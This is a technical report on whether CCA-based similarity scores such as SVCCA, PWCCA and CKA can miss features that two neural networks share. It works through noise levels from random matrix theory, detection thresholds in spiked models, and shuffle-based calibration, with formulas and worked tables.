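# Can CCA-based similarity scores miss features that two neural networks share?

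## How CCA is used to compare two networks

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two sets of measurements on the same objects. Harold Hotelling published it in 1936, and Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues brought it to deep neural networks in *SVCCA* (2017). A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same inputs and records the activations in one layer of each. CCA turns the two recordings into a list of correlations between 0 and 1, which most people average into a single similarity score.

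A low mean correlation does not necessarily mean that two networks have learned mostly different features, because some of the individual correlations can still be high. notebook.community's *Introduction* reproduces an example from the tutorial for the official code, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tutorial uses 10,000 test images to compare a 500-neuron layer in two networks of the same design, from separate training runs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 500 correlations average 0.41, but the 20 highest average 0.96. For two tables of random numbers of the same size, the mean correlation is 0.19.

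Some published studies conclude from low CCA scores that two networks learned different representations. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared image classifiers pretrained on everyday photographs with classifiers pretrained on radiology scans. From the CCA scores they concluded that the two kinds may converge to "distinct intermediate representations", even though their predictions stayed similar. Two networks can reach the same outputs from dissimilar representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, so the similar predictions don't refute this conclusion. An earlier medical-imaging paper, *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), was more careful about what counts as a low score. It first scored pairs of networks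 that differed only in their random seed. In large models, a pretrained network and one trained from scratch scored noticeably below that baseline, which Raghu and colleagues took to mean that the two learn different representations. Such a baseline accounts for anything that lowers all the scores equally, but not for anything that lowers one comparison's score more than the other's.

The inference from a low score to different features matters most for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally. Researchers do this slow work one model at a time, so they would like to know when a finding carries over to another model. Some evidence suggests that findings can carry over. *NinaXander* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who compared language models of two quite different architectures, Transformers and Mamba, and reported that most of their features are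 similar. They found the same for induction circuits, the mechanism that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. A researcher who has traced such a circuit in one model, then concludes from a low score that the next model has different features, may discard a result that would have held.

### Representations, covariance and whitening

The first network's representation is a matrix X of activations, with one row for each of n probe inputs (the inputs on which both networks are compared) and one column for each of p neurons. The second network's matrix Y has one row for each of the same n inputs and one column for each of its q neurons. We subtract each column's mean to leave only variation across inputs.

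The covariance matrix Σ_X = XᵀX/n then holds the variance of each neuron on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XY = XᵀY/n holds the covariances between neurons in one network and neurons in the other. Principal components are the directions in activation space along which a representation varies most. The first has the largest variance of any direction, and each later one has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They are the eigenvectors of Σ_X, and the eigenvalues are their variances. Whitening rescales every principal component to variance 1. All directions then have equal variance, so a quantity that accounted for very little of the variance in the original activations counts as much as one that accounted for most of it.

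In this report, a shared feature is a quantity that can be read out linearly (as a weighted sum of neurons) from both representations, perhaps with noise. If both networks encode a quantity but one encodes it only nonlinearly, it doesn't count as shared, and CCA can't detect it.

### Canonical correlations

Choose one weighted sum of the first network's neurons and one of the second's so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs. That correlation is the first canonical correlation. Then choose a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own network, again with the highest correlation available. Carry on until the smaller layer has no directions left, which gives min(p, q) correlations in decreasing order. In symbols,

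$$r_i = \max_{a_i,\, b_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xa_i, Yb_i), \qquad Xa_i \perp Xa_j,\quad Yb_i \perp Yb_j \quad \text{for all } j<i.$$

Nobody has to search for these one by one. Whiten both representations, take the cross-covariance of the results, and its singular values are the canonical correlations:

$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}.$$

The letter r stands here for a sample correlation, computed from n inputs, and ρ for the population correlation that unlimited inputs would give.

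For example, suppose two networks each have a two-neuron layer, and their outputs depend on three quantities, s, u and v, that each take the values +1 and −1. Eight probe inputs cover every combination once, so the three quantities are exactly uncorrelated. The first network's neurons output s + 3u and u, and the second network's output s + 3v and v. Compared neuron by neuron, the networks look almost unrelated, since the best match, between the two first neurons, has a correlation of 0.1. But in either network, subtracting three times the second neuron from the first leaves exactly s, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The remaining signal is u in the first network and v in the second, so the second canonical correlation is 0.

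Geometrically, each neuron's column of n activations is a vector in n-dimensional space, and a layer's columns span a subspace, which in the example is a plane. The correlation of two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between them, so the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. In the example, the two planes share a line (angle 0°, cosine 1) and are otherwise perpendicular (90°, cosine 0), like two adjoining walls of a room.

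### From a list of correlations to one score

The simplest summaries are the mean of the r_i and the mean of their squares, each over min(p, q) correlations. Two papers that both report a "mean CCA" may have computed different things, because the official code by default averages only the leading correlations that make up 98% of the total, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes when describing its own experiments.

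SVCCA, for singular vector CCA, adds a step in front:

1. Centre both representations and find their principal components.
2. In each, keep the fewest leading components that together explain 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the resulting correlations.

Step 2 is ambiguous. In the main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix uses 99% of the summed singular values, which are the square roots of the variances (up to a constant). The appendix rule keeps more components.

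Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) comes from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. It keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. If h_i is the i-th canonical variable of the first network (the column Xa_i, scaled to unit length) and x_j is the column of its j-th neuron, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i r_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

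A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for a lot of the original activations. The weights come from only one network, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

Two other methods skip the whitening. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in the other. Its linear form is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XY, divided by a term that normalises for scale, and is equivalent to a CCA that weights each direction in proportion to its variance. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for pairs of directions, as CCA does, but maximises their covariance instead of their correlation. These directions are the singular vectors of the unwhitened Σ_XY.

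These choices greatly affect the scores. The table shows the scores for the two-neuron example, calculated from the formulas, alongside those notebook.community gives for the MNIST pair.

| Score | Two-neuron example | MNIST pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Mean squared correlation | 0.50 | – |
| SVCCA | 0.08 (99% of variance, one component kept) | 0.73 (20 components kept) |
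| PWCCA | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | – |

On MNIST, favouring the high-variance directions raises the score, so the two networks must agree more in those directions than in others. In the two-neuron example, the shared quantity s carries one eleventh of the variance, and every method that favours variance gives the pair a lower score, although both networks contain s without noise. PLS does no better, because its first pair of directions is the first neuron of each network, and these two neurons have a correlation of 0.1.

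### What the method was for

Multiplying either representation by any invertible matrix does not change the CCA result. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, although earlier work had tried to pair them one by one. The next layer's weights can undo any invertible mixing of a layer's neurons, so two layers that differ only by such a mixing can support exactly the same computation. A score that ignores the mixing can compare different layers and architectures, and it takes little enough computation to run on every pair of layers throughout training. Raghu and colleagues compared two small networks that had learned the same toy task from different starting points, and found that the most active neurons looked nothing alike but the leading SVCCA directions looked almost identical.

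The SVCCA paper also describes a weakness in plain CCA. Suppose layer A has 50 dimensions and layers B and C have 200 each. Fifty dimensions in each of B and C match A perfectly, but B's other 150 are noise while C's other 150 are useful. CCA returns fifty 1s in both cases, so its output doesn't distinguish the noise from the useful directions. SVCCA's variance cut was meant to fix this by removing the noise first, assuming that noise has low variance. The paper gave good evidence that most directions are dispensable. In a 512-neuron layer, the top 25 SVCCA directions alone gave nearly the full accuracy.

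Morcos and colleagues thought the problem was the averaging. Networks don't use all the dimensions of a layer, so a mean over all of them "will typically underestimate the degree of similarity", and they proposed PWCCA to correct this. It is a little odd, then, that in the same paper they treated a low score as a sign of real difference. Networks trained on the correct labels had PWCCA distances (one minus the score) well above zero in their later layers, and the researchers took this to suggest that the solutions were "quite diverse".

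Researchers disagree about whether linear invariance is desirable. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and networks from different starting points develop similar large principal components. A score that ignores scale discards this information. The objection is fair if the aim is to summarize overall resemblance, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether both networks have a particular feature, since that feature may have low variance.

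CKA has since replaced SVCCA for much of this work, but SVCCA remains in use. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded for networks with independent starting points, but still reports it as a second measure. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) applies it to pairs of independently trained text-embedding models, keeping only the top 64 or 128 components, and takes the consistently high correlations as a sign of a strong shared subspace. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studies models that miscount objects in pictures, using one set of probes (small predictors trained on a model's activations) for the true count and another for the count the model gives. It takes low SVCCA between the two sets' weights as evidence that the two counts occupy different subspaces.

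### Three readings of a low score

"These networks have different features" can mean at least three things. The networks may share no features, so that every population canonical correlation is zero. They may share only a few, so that a handful of correlations are near 1 and the rest are zero. Or they may share features only weakly, so that the correlations are well above zero but modest.

Two networks can both track a feature reasonably well and still have a mediocre canonical correlation. Suppose a readout from each network correlates at 0.7 with the feature, and the errors of the two readouts are unrelated. The readouts then correlate with each other at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

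Two networks can have the same mean CCA whether they share a few directions strongly or many weakly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) has a pair of image classifiers with nearly equal test losses, two-dimensional representations and a mean CCA of 0.55, which the paper treats as highly dissimilar. The two correlations could both be 0.55, or they could be 1.00 and 0.10, in which case the networks share one direction perfectly and almost nothing else. Wider layers allow many more combinations with the same mean. In a layer of 500 neurons, 20 perfectly shared directions and 480 unrelated ones have a population mean of 0.04, and so do 500 directions that all correlate at 0.04. The mean of the squared correlations is 0.04 in the first case and 0.0016 in the second, but few papers report both averages.

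The difference matters a lot when deciding whether a finding carries over to the second network. If the finding is about one of the twenty features, it may well hold there, and a mean of 0.04 is no evidence against it.

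## What the score looks like when nothing, or very little, is shared

On a limited number of probe inputs, the measured mean for such layers would be well above 0.04. Two 500-neuron layers that share nothing have a mean sample correlation of 0.19 over 10,000 inputs, which is the figure for random tables in the MNIST tutorial. Over 2,000 inputs it would be about 0.44, higher than the 0.41 of the two trained MNIST networks. CCA picks the weights that maximize correlation on the inputs used, and with 500 weights to choose for each layer, it finds substantial correlation by chance.

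This noise level depends on n, p and q, so a researcher can calculate it before looking at any activations. Here, "unrelated" means that the two sets of activations are statistically independent. Two untrained networks that process the same images are not unrelated in this sense, because both sets of activations depend on the pixels. Numbers below without a named source are new calculations from the formulas, not published results.

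### The average score of two unrelated layers

If the layers are unrelated, the two subspaces whose angles give the canonical correlations point in random directions relative to each other.

Choose p perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and project each one onto the second. If the vectors are the canonical variables, the projections have lengths r₁, r₂ and so on, so their squared lengths add up to the sum of the squared correlations. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same total. It is therefore enough to know what happens to a single random unit vector. Its n squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. Rotate the axes so that the first q of them span the second subspace. The squared length of the projection is then a sum of q squared coordinates, which averages q/n. Adding this up over p vectors gives

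$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i^2\Big] = \frac{pq}{n}.$$

There are min(p, q) correlations, so the mean squared correlation is max(p, q)/n. For p = q = 512 and n = 2000, the squared correlations sum to 131 and their mean is 0.256. The mean does not depend on the width of the smaller layer, so comparing a 10-neuron layer with a 512-neuron one would also give 0.256.

This doesn't require Gaussian activations. Suppose a researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in the first network sit beside some other input's activations in the second. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the sum is exactly pq/(n−1), whatever the activations look like, provided that no neuron in a layer is a weighted sum of the others. (The 1 appears because subtracting the column means uses up a dimension. It makes almost no difference at these sizes.)

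### Wachter's distribution and the noise edge

An average of 0.256 could come from correlations that are all about 0.5, or from a wide range. Wachter settled the question in 1980, in a result that Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, call seminal. Let n, p and q grow together, with c1 = p/n and c2 = q/n fixed. The histogram of the squared correlations then approaches a fixed curve, and most of the correlations stay away from zero although every population correlation is zero. In the notation of Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA*, the height of the curve at a squared correlation x, when c1 + c2 < 1, is

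$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(d_+ - x)(x - d_-)}}{2\pi \min(c_1,c_2)\, x(1-x)}, \qquad d_- \le x \le d_+,$$

$$d_\pm = c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2 \pm 2\sqrt{c_1c_2(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}.$$

The upper end, d₊, is the noise edge: the largest squared correlation that two unrelated representations produce in the large-size limit.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025) prove in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that, for Gaussian data, the curve is the same however strongly the neurons within a layer correlate with each other. This is because CCA is invariant to linear mixing. They also simulated two independent tables of 500 samples, one with 100 variables and the other with 150, and got sample correlations "far from being zero". For those sizes, the formula puts the squared correlations between 0.01 and 0.75.

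With p = q = 512 and n = 2000, c1 and c2 are both 0.256, and the formula for the noise edge simplifies to 4 × 0.256 × 0.744 = 0.762. The top correlation from pure noise is therefore √0.762, or about 0.87, and it varies little between pairs of layers. By Bykhovskaya and Gorin's theorem on the fluctuations of the largest correlation, the top correlation between unrelated layers of this size would exceed 0.875 only about one time in twenty.

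The number of inputs makes an enormous difference. The table gives the noise levels for two unrelated 512-neuron layers.

| Probe inputs | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a mean CCA of 0.4 means very little unless the paper also gives the layer widths and the number of inputs. The same formulas apply to SVCCA, with the number of retained components in place of p and q, which makes its noise level much lower. For the 20 components kept in the MNIST comparison, the noise level is a mean correlation of about 0.04, while the trained networks scored 0.73.

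Two datasets can be related even when the result looks like noise. *Large dimension forecasting models and random singular value spectra* (Bouchaud, Laloux and colleagues, 2008), which derives the same curve by a different route, compares 34 US inflation indices with 76 other economic indicators over 265 months. Oil prices were clearly correlated with energy prices one month later, with correlations around 0.6 for those pairs of series. Yet the full comparison at a one-month lag gave a list of correlations indistinguishable from pure noise, whose edge was at 0.806. Dropping the combinations with very little variance left 50 directions on one side and 16 on the other. The edge then fell to 0.642, well below the top correlation of about 0.81.

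### When correlations must equal 1

The last two rows of the table follow from geometry alone. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share at least a line, because 2 + 2 is one more than 3. Likewise, subspaces of dimension p and q in n-dimensional space must share at least p + q − n dimensions whenever that number is positive. Every direction in the overlap can be written as a weighted sum of either network's neurons, so its correlation is exactly 1. Two 512-neuron layers on 1,000 inputs have at least 24 such correlations, even if one layer's activations are random numbers. In Bouchaud and colleagues' limiting distribution, these forced correlations appear as a spike at 1 as soon as c1 + c2 exceeds 1.

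If p reaches n, the first layer's columns span the whole space. Any column of Y is then a weighted sum of columns of X, and every correlation equals 1. The same happens if q reaches n. CCA can no longer distinguish any pair of networks from any other, which is part of why Kornblith and colleagues argued against using it on wide layers. (After centring, both thresholds come one neuron earlier.)

Software doesn't always report this as a score of 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) simulated unrelated layers of equal width d and found that mean CCA peaks near d = n and then falls in proportion to n/d. This is likely because only about n correlations are nonzero beyond that point, all equal to 1, and dividing their sum by d gives n/d. A low mean CCA from a layer much wider than the number of inputs may therefore reflect only its width.

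### Adding one shared feature

Suppose the two layers are unrelated except for one pair of directions with population correlation ρ. Linear mixing doesn't affect CCA, so we can pick coordinates in which one column from each network, x and y, carries the shared feature and all other columns are noise.

Build up each subspace one column at a time, with the noise columns first. When x comes last, it adds one new unit vector u, which is the part of x that the noise columns cannot reproduce, rescaled to length 1. In the second network, y adds a unit vector v in the same way. The sum of squared correlations now has four parts:

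- the first network's noise columns against the second's
- u against the second network's noise columns
- v against the first network's noise columns
- u against v, which contributes (u·v)².

Only (u·v)² differs from the case where nothing is shared. The first three parts keep the same averages, because neither x nor y is related to the other network's noise.

Projecting out p − 1 noise columns removes a fraction c1 of the squared length of x and leaves 1 − c1. For y, 1 − c2 remains. Whatever x and y have in common must survive both projections, which leaves a fraction (1 − c1)(1 − c2) of it. Dividing by the lengths of the two remainders gives

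$$u\cdot v \approx \frac{\rho\,(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}{\sqrt{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}} = \rho\sqrt{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)},$$

so the shared feature raises the sum by about ρ²(1 − c1)(1 − c2).

We can check the formula at ρ = 1, where one correlation is exactly 1 and the rest come from two random 511-dimensional subspaces of a 1,999-dimensional space. The expected sum is 1 + 511²/1999 = 131.63, compared with 131.07 for pure noise. This rise of 0.55 matches the formula, which gives 0.744² = 0.55. The rise is smaller than 1 because the shared feature takes up a direction in each layer that would otherwise have added some chance correlation.

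A rise of 0.55, divided by 512, is about 0.001, so if two networks share one feature perfectly, their mean squared correlation goes from 0.256 to 0.257. No reader of a paper would notice that. The feature would be obvious in the full list of correlations, though, because the top one would be 1.00 instead of the 0.87 that noise alone gives.

### One strong feature against fifty weak ones

Whether a rise of 0.55 is even detectable depends on how much the sum varies by chance. Write P_X and P_Y for the n × n matrices that project onto the two subspaces. The sum of squared correlations is the trace of P_X P_Y, which is the same as multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up. Subtract from each matrix its average over random rotations, (p/n)I for the first and (q/n)I for the second. The squared entries of the remainders then add up to p(1 − c1) and q(1 − c2). A symmetric n × n matrix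 has about n²/2 free entries, and a random rotation spreads the first remainder evenly over all of them. The variance of the sum is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-c_1)\cdot q(1-c_2)}{n^2/2} = 2c_1c_2(1-c_1)(1-c_2).$$

The variance formula in *Independence test for high dimensional data based on regularized canonical correlation coefficients* (2015) reduces to the same expression once its ratios are converted to c1 and c2.

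At p = q = 512 and n = 2000, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.27. The perfectly shared feature moves the sum by about two standard deviations, and a feature with ρ = 0.7 moves it by one. Even if we know the exact noise level, the average is poor evidence about any one feature.

Fifty features at ρ = 0.5 each add 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14 to the sum, for a total of 6.9. This raises the mean square only from 0.256 to 0.270, but the increase is about 26 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. None of the fifty would show up individually, because at these sizes a direction needs a population correlation of about 0.59 to stand clear of the noise edge. In this case the average shows evidence of shared features that can't be seen in the largest correlations.

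| What the layers share (p = q = 512, n = 2000) | Mean square | Rise in the sum | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.256 | – | – |
| One feature, ρ = 1 | 0.257 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Fifty features, ρ = 0.5 | 0.270 | 6.9 | 26 |

The standard deviation of the sum depends on c1 and c2 but not on the size of the layers. If the widths and the number of inputs all grow tenfold, one perfectly shared feature still moves the sum by two standard deviations, although it raises the mean square by only a tenth as much. Collecting more inputs for the same layers makes the feature stand out more. With 20,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.035 and the feature moves the sum by 27 standard deviations. But the mean square only rises from 0.0256 to 0.0275, so a reader who doesn't know the noise level would still miss the feature.

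The figure of 0.27 applies to roughly Gaussian activations. If a few inputs dominate each layer, as can happen when neurons fire rarely but strongly, the sum varies more.

### Measuring the noise level by shuffling

Researchers can avoid the Gaussian assumption by measuring the noise level on their own activations. Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the inputs of one network at least 200 times and computing the score each time. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. They prefer shuffling to formulas such as Wachter's because the formulas are sensitive to preprocessing. The method's guarantee requires interchangeable inputs. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping.

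The correction changed a prominent result. Earlier work had reported, partly on the evidence of CKA, that vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs as inputs and layers with up to eight times as many units as there were inputs. Before the correction, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they no longer found a systematic increase with size. SVCCA, run on a smaller set of pairs, also lost its trend. However, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above their shuffled versions, so the models did share something, even though the evidence that they share more as they grow had disappeared.

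A reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), disputes part of this. The scores are maxima over all pairs of layers, and the threshold for a maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest noise level. If that level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can reverse a trend even though the representations haven't changed. This seems a fair objection to comparing calibrated maxima across models of different sizes. It is a weaker objection to testing whether one particular pair of layers scores above its own noise level.

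Calibration also leaves the dilution in place. In the example above, calibrating the mean square with a threshold of about 0.257 gives the fifty weak features a score of 0.02. The accompanying significance test would give p ≈ 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles, so here the p-value is far more informative than the score. The single perfect feature is harder to detect because its expected sum is barely above the threshold. About a third of the time, the test would miss it and the calibrated score would be exactly zero, even though the two networks share the feature without any noise.

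## The threshold below which CCA loses a shared direction

A single shared feature barely changes the average correlation, but a perfectly shared one appears at the top of the full list of correlations. Networks rarely encode a feature perfectly, so they must share it strongly enough for the top of the list to differ from noise. Random matrix theory gives this threshold exactly for large layers, and it is high. With two 512-neuron layers and 2,000 probe inputs, a pair of readouts, one from each network, can have a true correlation of 0.5 and the top of the list will still look the same as it would for unrelated networks.

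### The theorem

Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*. Statisticians call their setting a spiked model, because a few nonzero correlations stand out from a background of zeros. It makes three assumptions:

- The activations are Gaussian, and the inputs are independent draws.
- Only a fixed number of population canonical correlations are nonzero, and this number does not grow with the layers.
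- p, q and n grow in proportion, with c1 + c2 below 1.

Neurons within a layer may correlate with each other in any way, because CCA ignores linear mixing.

Under these assumptions, a shared direction with population correlation ρ produces an outlier only if

$$\rho^2 > \rho_c^2 = \sqrt{\frac{c_1c_2}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}}.$$

Its squared sample correlation then converges to

$$\gamma = \rho^2\left(1-c_1+\frac{c_1}{\rho^2}\right)\left(1-c_2+\frac{c_2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

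which lies above the noise edge d₊. If no shared direction exceeds the threshold, the top squared correlation converges to d₊ itself, just as it does when the layers share nothing. If there are several shared directions, each one above the threshold produces its own outlier and the others produce none.

The first formula gives the square of the threshold correlation. For 512 neurons and 2,000 inputs, the square is 0.344, so the threshold is a correlation of 0.59. Bao and colleagues write r for the squared correlation, so a reader could easily mistake 0.344 for the correlation itself and think CCA is much more sensitive than it is.

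When the layers have equal width, so that c1 = c2 = c, the outlier's sample correlation (not squared) converges to the simpler expression (1 − c)ρ + c/ρ. For ρ = 0.7 in the running example, that is 0.521 + 0.366 = 0.887. Its square is 0.786, slightly above the noise edge of 0.762. By the paper's formulas for the random fluctuations, the outlier has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Despite the small gap, a test with the one-in-twenty cutoff for unrelated layers (0.875, or 0.765 when squared) would detect the shared direction about 99 times in 100.

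Bao and colleagues checked the theorem on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 variables on one side, 1,000 on the other and 5,000 samples. At those sizes, the threshold is a correlation of 0.41. They planted four shared directions, with correlations of 0.71, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.40. The first three produced outliers, with squared sample correlations near the predicted 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. The fourth, just below the threshold, produced a squared sample correlation that stayed at 0.50, the upper edge of the noise.

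### Why there is a threshold

Suppose the layers share one direction. As before, we can choose coordinates in which one column from each network, x and y, carries it. If we remove x, the first network's remaining p − 1 columns are unrelated to the second network, so their squared correlations fill Wachter's range and stop at the noise edge. We then put x back.

None of the correlations can fall, and each can rise only as far as the old value of the one above it. The top correlation has none above it, so only it can rise above the noise range. A weak shared direction therefore leaves the top correlation at the upper edge of that range rather than lower.

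To find out whether the top correlation does leave, Bao and colleagues use the fact that a number z above the edge is a squared sample correlation only if it makes a certain determinant zero. The entries of the determinant are random, but they average over many inputs, so for large n they settle down to constants. What remains is an equation linking z to ρ². Solving it for ρ² tells us how strong a shared direction must be to put an outlier at z:

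$$\rho^2 = \frac{z - c_1 - c_2 + 2c_1c_2 + \sqrt{(z-d_-)(z-d_+)}}{2(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}.$$

An outlier at z = 1 requires ρ² = 1, and the required ρ² falls as z decreases towards the edge. At the edge, the square root is zero and the rest of the expression equals ρ_c². For a direction with ρ² below ρ_c², the equation has no solution above the edge.

The required strength stays above zero at the edge because Wachter's curve thins out there. The determinant involves an average of 1/(z − λ) over all the noise values λ, and the terms from the nearest values grow large as z approaches them. The average still stays finite because the curve's height falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. A shared direction that is too faint therefore produces no outlier. If many noise values were concentrated near the edge, the average would grow without limit, and even the faintest shared direction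 would produce an outlier.

The formula for the outlier's position needs some care here. Multiplied out, it reads

$$\gamma = c_1(1-c_2) + c_2(1-c_1) + (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\rho^2 + \frac{c_1c_2}{\rho^2}.$$

The third term grows with ρ and the fourth shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at the threshold, where γ = d₊. Below the threshold, the formula's value rises again as ρ decreases. For ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.78, which is above the edge, but there is no outlier there. This value is a false root introduced by squaring both sides of the equation.

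A direction with a true correlation of 0.7 can stand out from noise that reaches 0.87 because CCA maximizes the correlation on the sampled inputs. On 2,000 inputs, the true pair of readouts has a sample correlation close to 0.70, well inside the noise range. CCA increases this correlation by mixing into both readouts some noise directions that happen to agree on these particular inputs. The resulting pair reaches 0.887, slightly more than chance agreement alone can reach. When the true correlation is below 0.59, no such mixture has a higher sample correlation than pure noise.

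### How many inputs it takes

For two layers of equal width p, the threshold simplifies to

$$\rho_c = \sqrt{\frac{p}{n-p}}, \qquad\text{so an outlier requires}\qquad n > p\left(1+\frac{1}{\rho^2}\right).$$

CCA therefore needs more than five inputs per neuron to detect a direction with ρ = 0.5, and more than 101 to detect one with ρ = 0.1. The table gives the thresholds for 512-neuron layers. Its last two columns give the squared overlap between the direction CCA finds and the true one, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means the two are unrelated.

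| Probe inputs | Threshold ρ | Squared overlap if ρ = 0.7 | Squared overlap if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Once n is much larger than p, halving the threshold takes about four times as many inputs. This is usually manageable for small image classifiers, since running another 50,000 images through a network takes little compute. It is harder when inputs are scarce or layers are wide. Two layers of 4,096 neurons need more than 20,480 inputs before a direction with ρ = 0.5 can produce an outlier, and more than 410,000 for ρ = 0.1.

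The threshold rises to 1 as n falls to p + q, which is 1,024 here. With fewer inputs, some correlations are forced to equal 1, so the largest correlations are useless for detecting a shared direction. The correlations below 1 might still contain some information about ρ, but Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe this as an open question.

If the layers differ in width, the threshold depends on both widths, and narrowing either layer lowers it. With 2,000 inputs, the threshold is 0.31 for a 50-neuron layer and a 512-neuron layer, compared with 0.59 for two 512-neuron layers. Narrowing one layer may therefore let CCA detect a shared feature it would otherwise miss, as long as the narrowed layer keeps that feature. This may help even when the layer being narrowed is already the narrower one, whose width doesn't affect the average noise level.

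With a finite number of inputs, the change at the threshold is also somewhat gradual. Ma and Yang (2022), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, show that when the data have light enough tails, the transition between the two behaviours spans a range of ρ² whose width is of order n^(−1/3). For 2,000 inputs this is about 0.08, so the transition could extend from ρ = 0.59 to around 0.65, although the theory gives only the order of magnitude. At ρ = 0.65 the outlier's predicted position is 0.770, less than one standard deviation above the cutoff of 0.765, so the test would miss the direction fairly often.

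### Which direction CCA finds

A researcher can infer from an outlier that the networks share something. To find out what, the researcher has to look at the readouts that CCA returns, which are never exactly right when n is comparable to the layer widths.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin measure the error as an angle. The true and estimated readouts of the first network each give one value per probe input. Above the threshold, the angle θ between these two lists of values, treated as vectors, converges to a fixed value:

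$$\sin^2\theta = \frac{c_1(1-c_1)(1-\rho^2)\left[(1-c_2)\rho^2+c_2\right]}{\left[(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\rho^2-c_1c_2\right]\left[(1-c_1)\rho^2+c_1\right]}.$$

Swapping c1 and c2 gives the angle for the second network. Bykhovskaya and Gorin picture the result as a cone around the true readout. The estimate lies on the cone's surface, at a known angle from the axis but in an unknown direction.

Their main example has 1,000 variables on one side, 1,500 on the other, 8,000 samples and ρ² = 0.49. The outlier's predicted position is 0.66, above the noise edge of 0.52, so the two datasets clearly share something. Even so, the predicted angles between the estimated and true readouts are 25.2° and 28.4°, which correspond to correlations of only 0.90 and 0.88. In a simulation with three shared directions, the weakest had this same strength, and its angles were 25.6° and 27.8°. The strongest, with ρ = 0.95,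 had angles of 7.8° and 9.0°.

CCA's error can differ between the two networks. If one layer is very narrow compared with the number of inputs and the other isn't, CCA recovers the narrow layer's readout almost exactly but gets the wide layer's wrong. So a clean, interpretable direction in one network doesn't guarantee an equally clean partner in the other.

Pu and colleagues study the weights of the readout instead of its values on the probe inputs. They work in coordinates where the neurons in each layer are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If u is the true weight vector and û the estimate, both of unit length, then above the threshold

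$$\langle u,\hat u\rangle^2 \to \frac{1}{1+d}, \qquad d = \frac{c_1(1-\rho^2)\left[(1-c_2)\rho^2+c_2\right]}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\rho^4-c_1c_2}.$$

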